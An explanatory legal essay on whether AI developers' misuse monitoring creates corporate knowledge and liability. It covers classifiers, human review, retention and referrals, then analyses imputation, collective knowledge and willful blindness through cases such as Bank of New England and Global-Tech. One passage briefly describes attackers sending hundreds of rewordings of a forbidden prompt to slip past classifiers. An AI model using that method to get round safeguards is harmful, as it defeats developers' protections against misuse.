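# Does monitoring for AI misuse create corporate knowledge that rewards developers for not looking?

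## How AI developers detect misuse and what the law counts as knowledge

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, monitor their models for misuse, such as attempts to write malware, run frauds or plan attacks. They scan conversations automatically, store some of the text, have people read suspicious conversations, and close accounts. This monitoring is a safety practice, but it also creates records of what the company knew. In many areas of law, what a company owes the victim of a crime depends on what it knew about the criminal beforehand. A record that a user was planning violence may help the company stop that user, but if the company fails to, the victim's lawyer can show the jury the same record.

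Whether a developer is legally safer not looking for misuse depends on how the monitoring works and on what the law counts as knowledge.

### From a score to a police report

In a hypothetical case, a man who has lost his warehouse job spends several evenings asking a chatbot how fire moves through stacked pallets, which sprinkler valves a person can close by hand, and how often a night guard usually walks the floor.

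Each message passes through classifiers, automated systems that score a conversation for signs of one kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude that are prompted or specially trained for the job. Several run at once during the chat, and together they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists classifiers, along with reasoning models and blocklists. Both companies also use hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The warehouse man's conversation has a score on a server, but nobody at the company has seen that score.

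If the number is high enough, the system flags the conversation, and software can act on the flag immediately. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that governs how the model behaves, so that the model answers more cautiously. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from answering at all. The man may therefore be refused an answer on the third evening even though no one at the company knows about him.

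A person may then read the conversation. OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can find a violation, pass the case up for closer study, or dismiss it as low risk. It is harder to tell how many flags a person reviews. OpenAI's April post presents review as the step after a flag, but on its *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated a week later, the company says only that its team "may review" flagged content.

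Once a reviewer opens the warehouse conversation, a person knows about it. If the reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off the man's access immediately, which can include closing his other accounts and blocking new ones. He can appeal. A small subset of cases goes on to investigators, who rate the danger against structured criteria. If they see an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, the company tells the police.

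Such referrals are rare relative to the size of the service. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and no earlier figure for comparison. Reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which American law requires, are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic also refers users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, retells a San Francisco Standard story about a user who claimed, on a Friday in August, to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man said he had been joking. If he had been serious, a court would have wanted to know who at the company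 had read which messages between Friday and Tuesday.

A court would look at the stored log. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally erases a deleted consumer chat within 30 days. If its systems have flagged the chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, so a score can outlast the text by five years. A jury could then learn that software once rated the warehouse man's chat a violation but have no way to check whether the software was right.

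Business customers often get different terms. Many use zero data retention, a setting under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models and began keeping that traffic for 30 days. Its reason was that some attacks only show up across many requests. For example, someone might send hundreds of slight rewordings of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that by default no employee can read the stored text. A few approved reviewers can open it, for example after it is flagged, and every opening is recorded in a log they cannot alter. These controls protect customers' privacy, and they also create a precise record of when a person at the company first knew about misuse.

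Both companies have since designed systems that monitor for misuse while limiting what their own staff see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a preview from August, describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's traffic and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff never see the content, even after a flag, except for images that may be CSAM. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published a month later, describes a system in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the flags go to the customer's security team, so no Anthropic employee needs to review them. The companies present these designs as an answer to the strict rules that banks, hospitals and law firms have about who may read their files. The companies don't mention liability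 in either document, but the designs show that a developer can choose who learns about possible misuse.

### States of mind, from none to intent

Suppose the man sets the fire and it badly injures the guard. The guard sues the developer, and a prosecutor considers charges. The legal rule that applies determines what they would have to prove about the company's state of mind, and the rules can be roughly ranked by how demanding they are.

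- Strict liability requires no state of mind at all. If the model caused the injury, the developer pays, however careful it was. Courts apply this to activities such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They are slow to lengthen the list, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out.
- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The guard would have to show that a careful company would have had safeguards good enough to stop this man. He would not have to show that anyone at the company had heard of him.
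- Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead regardless. An executive who read a test report warning that the model coached arsonists, and released it unchanged, might qualify.
- Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who should have known. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, gives the example of facts that a diligent person could find in public records. The guard's lawyer would say that the flagged conversation sat in a review queue for a week and that any competent company would have opened it.
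- Actual knowledge means that someone was in fact aware. A reviewer read the messages and understood that the man meant to burn the building.
- Intent, or purpose, is at the top. The developer wanted the warehouse to burn. Outside a company that sets out to serve criminals, this hardly ever happens.

The more culpable mental states are hard to prove. In a 2023 Supreme Court opinion on criminal threats, excerpted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a person acts knowingly when aware that a result is "practically certain to follow". A reviewer who thinks the warehouse man is probably fantasising is far from that certain. Recklessness can be hard to prove too. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for lawyers who work on generative AI, describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people.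 Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

Most injured people would start with a negligence claim, and monitoring can either help or hurt a developer's defense. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Developers would struggle to claim that, since they warn about misuse themselves, though van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ, as they have over gun makers' liability for shootings. Courts also treat a departure from an industry's usual safety practice as strong evidence of carelessness, so once most large developers run classifiers, a developer that runs none will have to justify that choice. But a flag that nobody followed up is also evidence of carelessness, and it is more vivid because it records a specific date and name.

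### When a company knows, and what it knows

Because a company has no mind of its own, the law attributes its employees' knowledge to it. Under this rule, called imputation, the company is treated as knowing what an employee learns at work, at least where it matters to that employee's job. If a junior reviewer reads the warehouse conversation, the company is treated as knowing about it immediately, even if no manager ever hears of it. Some courts have gone further and added together what several employees separately knew, a doctrine called collective knowledge.

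It also matters whether a developer's knowledge of misuse is general or specific. Every large developer has general knowledge that some users plan fraud or violence. Specific knowledge means knowing that a particular account is planning it. Anthropic has one tool that groups conversations into broad topic clusters, so its staff can learn how common a problem is without learning who is behind it. Another technique, hierarchical summarization, summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs that a particular account is engaged in misuse. Because this second technique produces specific knowledge, it carries more legal weight for the company that runs it.

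The difference matters most in secondary liability, which is liability for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. General knowledge does very little to help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil suit under an antiterrorism statute, the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that providing a generic service that bad actors misuse does not meet that standard.

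Even fairly direct warnings may not be enough to prove that a company knew about misuse. Just Security compares two prosecutions. The government indicted FedEx in 2014 for carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies. It alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned the company, and that FedEx kept shipping after pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. The other prosecution was of the managers of Backpage, a classified-ads site whose staff had edited prostitution ads to get them past the site's own rules, coached advertisers on wording and capped the number of child-exploitation alerts they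 sent out. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.

On this evidence, a flag alone would not make a developer an accomplice to arson, because accomplice liability requires knowledge, and knowledge is seldom enough. A flag hurts the company more under rules that require a less culpable mental state than purpose.

Some of those rules impose knowledge-triggered liability, meaning that the company owes a duty only once it knows of the wrongdoing. If a statute required developers to tell the police when they know a user is planning violence, a developer whose reviewer read the warehouse conversation and did nothing would have broken it, but a developer that never scanned anything would not. A statute could instead impose a duty to look by requiring reasonable monitoring. The developer that never scanned anything would then have broken the law before the man typed anything.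 Negligence can work either way, depending on whether a court accepts that reasonable care includes monitoring users at all.

### The score that nobody read

It is unclear whether a company knows about a conversation that its software flagged but no employee reviewed. In the warehouse example, the software scored the conversation as likely violence, and may even have refused to continue it, but no employee opened the file.

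The closest Supreme Court authority comes from pension law. Under the federal statute on employee benefits, a worker with "actual knowledge" of a breach by the people who run the pension plan has three years to sue. Intel argued that a former employee named Sulyma had sued too late because he had received documents disclosing the plan's investments. SHRM reported that Intel had electronic evidence that he had visited the website hosting them, but he said he did not recall reading them. The Court unanimously sided with him in 2020. It held that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of what is in disclosures he received but did not read, according to SCOTUSblog's *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma*. Shearman & Sterling's *US Supreme Court Holds Plaintiffs Need Actual Knowledge* quotes the Court as saying that to have actual knowledge of something, "one must in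 fact be aware of it".

An unread score can be compared to unopened mail, and on that view the developer did not know what it showed. The view is stronger because a score is only an estimate, and most conversations that look alarming to software are harmless. In a hypothetical example, one conversation in 100,000 involves a real plan for violence, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would flag 90 real plans and about 10,000 harmless conversations out of ten million, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. If every flag counted as knowledge, the company would be said to know thousands of things that were false.

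But the analogy is loose. Sulyma's case concerned one man's knowledge and a deadline in one statute. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* notes that the Court distinguished actual knowledge from constructive or imputed knowledge. A company knows things only by imputation, so that distinction cannot apply to companies unchanged. Sulyma's unread disclosures also had no effect on what he did, whereas a classifier score can change how the developer's product treats the user within seconds. A jury may find it odd that a company could act on a fact it did not know. The developer also built the classifier to detect misuse and chose how high a score must be before anyone looks.

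The defence is weaker still where the rule asks only for constructive knowledge, because the company could easily have read a flag in its own queue. The Court also left a way around its own holding. Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* points to the Court's suggestion that a plaintiff can prove actual knowledge by circumstantial evidence or by showing willful blindness, meaning that the defendant strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

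Imputation also does not settle whether a company knows what its monitoring software finds. The doctrine developed for people who act on behalf of others, and the law has traditionally treated software as a tool. A court could follow that tradition and hold that a company knows only what some person in it knows. It could equally decide that a company that uses software for monitoring knows what the software finds. OpenAI's new design for business customers makes the choice harder, because an employee who receives an alert marked "violence, high severity" knows something specific about one customer but cannot read what the user wrote.

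### Why a developer might prefer not to look

A company that looks for misuse will find some but will not stop all of it. Each case it finds and fails to stop will leave a record of what information the company had and when. A company that did not look has no such record, and if the law imposes duties only on companies that know of the misuse, it may owe the victim nothing. A developer that cared only about lawsuits might therefore scan less, raise the score needed to trigger a flag, hire fewer reviewers, or delete logs sooner.

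Ramakrishnan makes a broader version of this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects the prospect of tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, which he finds especially troubling because society relies so heavily on developers to discover those risks. He is writing about new and poorly understood dangers of the technology rather than about individual users, but the reasoning also applies to monitoring for misuse. Developers also have legal reasons to monitor, because monitoring prevents some of the injuries that lead to lawsuits, and a developer that doesn't monitor may look careless to a jury.

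## Bank of New England: adding together what employees know

Imputation is easy to apply when one employee knows all the relevant facts. In a large company, those facts are often spread among several people who never talk to each other, and American courts disagree about whether to treat the company as knowing all of them. The disagreement goes back to *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a criminal appeal over unreported cash withdrawals decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England.

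### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that on 31 occasions. Each time, he handed one teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received the whole sum in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

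The court readily decided that the bank should have reported the transactions, because the rules depended on how much cash changed hands, not on the number of checks. It was harder to determine what the bank had known. Failing to report was a crime only if the bank did so willfully, meaning it knew about the reporting requirement and intended to disobey it. The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers accused of aiding the failure to file, but convicted the bank on 31 counts.

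The trial judge had given the jurors two ways to find that the bank knew the rule. Under ordinary imputation, the bank knew that several checks could add up to a reportable withdrawal if any employee had learned this at work. The jurors could also add together what different employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B knew another and C a third, the judge said, "the bank knows them all".

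The bank objected that this let the jury convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". It argued that a company does not know a fact if one department has half of it and another department has the other half. The appeals court disagreed. Large companies divide knowledge among their employees when they divide up work, and the court held that the total is what the company knows about an operation. A company could not plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew all the facts. Because the bank was divided up like any large corporation, the court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

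Lawyers sometimes cite the case for more than it decided. A, B and C each knew part of the reporting rule. Nobody had to combine the facts about McDonough, because each teller who served him saw all the checks and all the cash. Adding together what employees knew could also establish only the bank's knowledge. Prosecutors had to prove willfulness separately, by showing either that an employee willfully failed to file or that the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". Jurors were to judge indifference by what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, check that they followed it, and respond to the information it received.

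A former teller testified that one of the bank's head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff guessed that he was a bookie and suspected that he was splitting the checks to avoid the reports. In August 1984 the bank learned that law enforcement was investigating him. It still had time to report his last withdrawal but did not, and the appeals court let the jury treat that as evidence of the bank's attitude. A jury could have convicted the bank on the head teller's knowledge alone, so the case is weak evidence of how far a prosecution can get only by adding together what employees know.

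But the court's reasoning went beyond the facts of the case. It wrote about a company's knowledge of "a particular operation", and thought it irrelevant whether the people running one part knew what the others were doing. That supports a broad reading, under which a company knows any fact that can be pieced together from what its employees separately know. On a narrow reading, courts may combine what employees separately know about a legal rule, but someone must know the facts, and the guilty attitude needs its own proof.

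### The D.C. Circuit refuses to add

The D.C. Circuit gave the most careful rejection of the broad reading in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). SAIC, an engineering contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials and promised to avoid conflicts of interest. It also worked for companies cleaning up a nuclear site in Tennessee, which was a source of such materials. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and won a judgment of about $6.5 million.

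At that trial, too, the judge had told jurors to combine what all the employees knew, this time into "one collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit threw out the fraud verdict and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the instruction allowed the jury to find fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Those facts would show carelessness at most, but Congress had defined "knowingly" in this statute to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and had meant to exclude honest mistakes and mere negligence.

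The court also explained why *Bank of New England* did not settle the matter, saying that the guilty intent in that case had depended on particular employees. This is hard to reconcile with the instruction there, which let the jury find willfulness in the bank's organization. The court argued more convincingly that the False Claims Act separately addresses companies that split up knowledge. If a contractor's structure keeps it from learning that its claims are false, the government can argue that the structure itself shows deliberate ignorance or recklessness. So the decision helps a company whose employees accidentally failed to share what they knew much more than one that deliberately kept them from sharing it.

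The same court has been even less willing to infer a company's intent by combining what its employees did or knew. In a 1996 case against Air France, it held that several employees' careless acts do not combine into a wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, it was "dubious" about inferring an intent to defraud from a mismatch between a company's public statements and its employees' collective knowledge.

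According to Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, most federal appeals courts require prosecutors to find one employee who knew everything needed for a conviction. At that time, only one court had clearly endorsed collective knowledge in the three decades since it entered corporate criminal law. *Bank of New England* is still the main authority for a prosecutor who wants to combine employees' knowledge, but the narrow reading of the case is the safer guide because later courts have insisted on separate proof of intent.

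### What each rule encourages

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks both rules are wrong because they confuse information with knowledge. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have five dollars, you have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. Under a rule that looks for one fully informed employee, facts that nobody has put together don't count as knowledge, so companies have a reason not to put them together.

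Diamantis gives the example, based on the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, of a gas pipeline that explodes and kills several people. Office staff knew the safety standards and field crews knew how the company ran the pipeline, but no one knew that the company was breaking the standards. Under the single-employee rule, the company did not knowingly break them. Diamantis argues that the result would be the same if an executive had deliberately stopped the two groups from communicating. Willful blindness would probably not supply the missing knowledge, because it concerns people who avoid learning something themselves, and this executive kept other people from learning it.

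British law has a similar gap. Courts traditionally looked for a guilty state of mind among a company's most senior people, and Parliament widened that test in 2023. *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* (Sarch, 2024) argues that the reform still doesn't cover senior managers who interfere with the flow of information so that no individual has the full guilty state of mind.

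Adding together everything employees know also has drawbacks. Diamantis quotes a court's warning that imputing every scrap of every employee's knowledge "would likely paralyze a corporation", and he expects companies under such a rule to overspend on compliance. He also cites Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who argued in 1997 that aggregation lets companies be convicted of knowing crimes for what is really negligence. That is a good objection to the broad reading, but it has less force against the narrow one, because a jury that must also find willfulness or flagrant indifference has to find something worse than carelessness.

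Diamantis would have courts ask how much effort the company would have needed to combine what its employees knew, and how obvious the result was, judged by what similar companies do with similar information. The less effort needed and the more obvious the result, the more readily a court should find that the company knew. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, from the University of Chicago Law Review, instead proposes that courts add up employees' knowledge when a company's internal regulatory systems have become too weak to do what the law requires of them.

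### Three employees and a fraud

Suppose a customer of an AI developer uses a chatbot to write text messages made to look as if they come from a bank's fraud department. A classifier flags the account. A reviewer reads three of the messages, guesses that they are for staff training, and dismisses the flag as low risk. A week later a support agent reads an email from a retired teacher who has lost $40,000. She has pasted in the messages that fooled her and thinks a chatbot wrote them. The agent cannot see which account they came from and sends a standard reply. In the same week an engineer notices that one account's traffic has gone up thirtyfold, checks that the servers can cope, and does nothing more. Over the next month the customer defrauds forty more people.

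Suppose also that a statute makes it a crime to knowingly provide services to a fraud.

On the broad reading, the developer probably knew. The reviewer knew what the account was writing, the support agent knew that messages like these had cost someone her savings, and the engineer knew that the account was producing them in bulk. Connecting these facts requires noticing that the teacher's messages match the flagged ones, which no employee did. But Diamantis observes that judges who aggregate employees' knowledge also credit companies with inferences of this kind, and that the doctrine sets no limit on how many. These judges would probably accept an inference that requires only comparing two texts. Cases where connecting the facts would take a week of investigation are harder, because the broad reading has no obvious stopping point.

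On the narrow reading, the developer did not know. The missing pieces are facts about a customer, not parts of a legal rule, and nobody was in the position of the bank tellers, who saw the whole transaction. A prosecutor would need evidence that the developer had consciously avoided the truth, such as managers ignoring two internal audits that warned that customer complaints never reached the review team. The jury in *Bank of New England* was allowed to infer knowledge from conscious avoidance, and evidence like this could also show flagrant indifference if the statute required willfulness.

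A court that refuses to aggregate would consider each employee's knowledge separately and acquit the developer. The reviewer comes closest to having the required knowledge, and if she had written "looks like a scam, no time to check", the prosecutor could build a case on her knowledge alone. If the statute defined knowledge as broadly as the False Claims Act does, the prosecutor could still argue, as the D.C. Circuit allowed, that the developer's structure showed recklessness or deliberate ignorance. The victims could also sue for negligence under any of these rules, since they would only have to show that a careful company would have connected the complaint to the flag.

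Under the broad reading, the outcome is less certain if nobody opened the flag. Only two employees then know anything relevant, and neither knows what the account was writing. Their combined knowledge is enough only if the court also counts the classifier's score as something the company knows, and no court has settled that. Having a person read flags could therefore complete the case against the developer.

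### Whether more monitoring adds to the sum

On the broad reading of Bank of New England, monitoring does create corporate knowledge, because a prosecutor can add together every flag and every reviewer's note. Diamantis expects this rule to push companies towards gathering and processing more information, because they will have to answer for it anyway. That is plausible for complaints and traffic figures, which a developer collects for ordinary business reasons, but less so for flags, which exist only if the developer chooses to run a classifier. A developer worried about what a prosecutor could add together could build a system that connects its flags to its complaints, but it would be cheaper to stop producing flags.

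Under the single-employee rule, extra pieces of information add little legal risk as long as they are spread among different employees. An investigator who puts them together creates the risk, because she becomes the one employee who knows everything. So the rule that most courts apply rewards a developer more for keeping its monitoring disconnected than for having no monitoring. This is a bad incentive, because messages that look harmless one at a time can be obviously fraudulent when someone reads them next to a complaint. The legal risk has not stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from investigating whole accounts, though it may affect how many investigators they hire.

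The narrow reading is better for a developer that monitors. A jury deciding whether a company was flagrantly indifferent will consider how it trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings, and a company with a working review team will have evidence to present. It will also have to explain any warnings it received and did not act on, as the bank had to for the months after August 1984.

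Governments can also require companies to combine the information they hold. In 1985 the First Circuit held that a different bank committed no crime when it failed to report a customer's purchases of checks, because it did not know he was splitting them up to avoid the reporting rules. The Treasury later amended those rules to make banks treat a customer's cash transactions as one if they totaled more than $10,000 in a day. An equivalent rule for AI developers might require them to compare fraud complaints with recent flags. The developer in the example would then be at fault if it didn't compare them, regardless of what its employees knew.

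### Measuring what a company could have found out

Two recent proposals would make a company's systems, and not only its employees, part of the test. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, defines corporate knowledge by how cheaply and reliably a company could establish a fact. The fact might be "this account is running a bank fraud". Perrier calls each way of checking it a pipeline. One pipeline might be a database search, then an AI summary of the results, then a check by a person. Its score runs from 0 to 1:

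score = (1 − total error) ÷ (1 + expected time ÷ reference time)

The reference time is a benchmark that depends on the context. The total error is the chance that at least one step fails. If the steps fail independently, it equals one minus the product of their chances of success. The company's score for a fact is that of its best available pipeline. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

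In the fraud example, suppose the developer could search its stored chats for the teacher's messages in six minutes, and the reference time is an hour. The search finds a match 95 per cent of the time, and the person who checks it is right 90 per cent of the time. Both steps therefore succeed 85.5 per cent of the time, which gives a total error of 14.5 per cent and a score of 0.855 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.78. With a threshold of 0.7, the developer counts as having known about the fraud even though nobody ran the search.

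Perrier then matches the scores to the law's mental states. Actual knowledge requires that the company ran the pipeline and that a cautious estimate of its score meets a high threshold. Constructive knowledge requires only that a good pipeline was available. Willful blindness requires that an available check needed almost no resources and was almost certain to be right, and that there is evidence the company deliberately avoided running it or set up its systems to avoid triggering it. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A search for them would take seconds, but a senior manager tells the compliance team to run no new screens until the next scheduled audit.

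This would close the loophole in the single-employee rule, because a company could not defend itself by keeping employees apart if a six-minute search would have combined what they knew. But it would create another loophole, because a company could lower its score by having worse systems. If the developer deleted its chats after a day, the search would find nothing and the score would be zero.

Perrier's own simulation has the same problem. It compares two imaginary companies searching a set of 62 documents, one with an old keyword search and the other with modern AI tools. On the task meant to illustrate actual knowledge, both found the answer without error, the old system in about six seconds and the new one in about two. The old system scored 0.63 and the new one 0.83, so with the threshold at 0.7, the formula treats the slower company as not knowing the answer it had found. Perrier argues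 that a company with poor systems may be negligent, and that a bank which declines to adopt its competitors' better fraud detection could have constructive knowledge of what it missed. But the formula scores only the pipelines available to the company. To find that the bank had constructive knowledge, a court would first have to decide which systems a company ought to have, which would mean recognizing a duty to look.

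The error term also needs care when the target is rare. The classifier in the earlier example was wrong about only one conversation in a thousand, so its reliability score would be close to 1, even though nearly all its flags were false alarms. Perrier recommends checking calibration, meaning that a system reporting 80 per cent confidence should be right about 80 per cent of the time. This check would expose the problem, but it is not part of the score.

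The model can show that a check was cheap and reliable, but to find willful blindness a court also needs evidence that someone suspected what the check would find. A developer could run millions of cheap searches on its users, and it isn't avoiding the truth every time it skips one. The manager who bans new screens after a regulator's warning looks guilty because of the warning and the ban, whether or not a court applies the model.

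Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, make a less mathematical proposal. They would have courts treat an AI system's goals as evidence of what the people behind it intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of how careful they were. Risk scores, logged warnings and the output of content-moderation software would all help show constructive knowledge. They draw an analogy to a drug company, which cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it.

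Part of this is ordinary evidence law, since courts already admit manufacturers' internal risk studies to prove what they knew. But Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they cite *Bank of New England* for the idea that employees' knowledge and purpose can be added into one corporate mind. The jury in that case could add up employees' knowledge but had to find willfulness separately. A score is also better evidence of some things than of others. Ten thousand fraud flags in a month show that a developer could foresee fraud on its service, but a single flag from a classifier that is usually wrong is weak evidence that it could foresee what one customer would do.

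The proposal's effect on monitoring depends on the legal claim. Mukherjee and Chang rely on *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that had no radios to receive storm warnings. They argue that a developer who ignores its own risk scores is in an even weaker position than the tugboat operator, who never had the warning. The operator lost even without the warning, so a negligence court could also fault a developer for having no classifiers to produce risk scores. The proposal therefore discourages monitoring mainly where a statute requires actual knowledge.

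## Global-Tech: when avoiding knowledge counts as having it

When a statute punishes only people who know about a wrong, the doctrine of willful blindness is the main limit on a company's ability to protect itself by making sure never to find out. The leading American authority on the doctrine is Global-Tech, a patent case about a deep fryer, and its test applies to some ways of not looking for misuse much better than to others.

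### The copied fryer

SEB, a French manufacturer, invented a home fryer whose outside stays cool. It patented the design in the United States in 1991 and sold the fryer there. In 1997 an American company, Sunbeam, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech Appliances, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. He missed SEB's patent and wrote that the product infringed none of the patents he had found. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Pentalpha heard about the suit the next month and went on selling the fryers to two other American companies.

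SEB then sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent until April 1998. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court agreed that SEB had to prove knowledge, but held by eight votes to one that proving willful blindness was enough. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a willfully blind defendant must personally believe that a fact is highly probable and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

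Pentalpha met both requirements. It had researched the market and thought SEB's technology was worth copying. Its chief executive, John Sham, was an inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no American patent markings. Alito found it even more telling that Sham had not told the lawyer the full story, and could imagine no reason for this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". Asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better knowing it, Sham said only that patent searches are not easy.

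The lower court had also ruled for SEB, but on the ground that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too loose. A company can know of a risk that is far from highly probable, and can disregard it without doing anything to avoid learning the truth.

Three imaginary fryer makers show the difference. A negligent one never thinks about patents, though a careful company would. A reckless one thinks there may well be a patent and sells the fryer anyway. A willfully blind one is fairly sure there is a patent and sets up a search that will probably miss it. The law treats only the willfully blind company as if it knew. A developer that spends too little on monitoring usually looks more like the negligent or reckless company.

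### Jewell and the reasons for not looking

Alito borrowed the test from criminal law, where the best-known case is the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Jewell* (1976). Charles Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. A man in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive it across. Jewell's friend refused the same offer because "it didn't sound right". Jewell looked in the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk. He saw the secret compartment but did not try to open it.

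The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he did not know about the drugs, provided that his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge and that people commonly say they know things they are not completely certain of. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented. Thirty-five years later he was the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, where he wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy.

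A developer that doesn't look for misuse will usually have a respectable reason, such as privacy or cost. American courts disagree about how much such reasons matter. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Carmen Denise Heredia* (2007), Heredia was driving her aunt's car with 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before a checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that her motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense later. Under this rule, an innocent motive does not protect someone who could have checked and chose not to, although someone with no real chance to check has not deliberately avoided the truth.

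Judge Andrew Kleinfeld objected that this rule would make FedEx a felon. FedEx knows some of its packages must contain drugs, but it doesn't open them because that would take time, cost money and offend customers. The majority answered that a tiny percentage of illegal packages doesn't make it highly probable that any particular package is illegal. But if one package leaked white powder and FedEx failed to investigate, a court could properly hold it liable.

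*4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, still does not require proof of motive. That court covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. According to the survey of case law in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019), most federal appeals courts take a similar view, but at least three require proof that the defendant wanted to preserve a defense.

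A good motive helps as evidence even where the law does not require a bad one. Pentalpha lost partly because Sham could not offer another explanation for withholding information from his lawyer. A developer that can show it chose not to look in order to protect hospital records has a much better explanation.

### Whether blindness is as bad as knowledge

Sarch, a legal philosopher, opens his book with the head of an imaginary car company who suspects his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never mention the subject again. Sarch argues that if ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to commit crimes without finding out the incriminating facts. But he thinks willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge only if it involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably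 inform oneself", in the definition that Webster (2021) quotes from his book. For Sarch, the person's motive for staying ignorant does not by itself determine whether it is as bad.

Other scholars give motive more weight. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive. He reports that Douglas Husak and Craig Callender would limit it to people who want to escape blame, and would punish even them less than people with actual knowledge. Simons also discusses one of Sarch's examples, in which a drug company declines to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many others. That choice may be wrong, but it is close enough to right that the company is less culpable than one that knows those patients will suffer severe harm. The same could be true of a developer that stops storing medical conversations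 because its customers have good reasons to keep them private.

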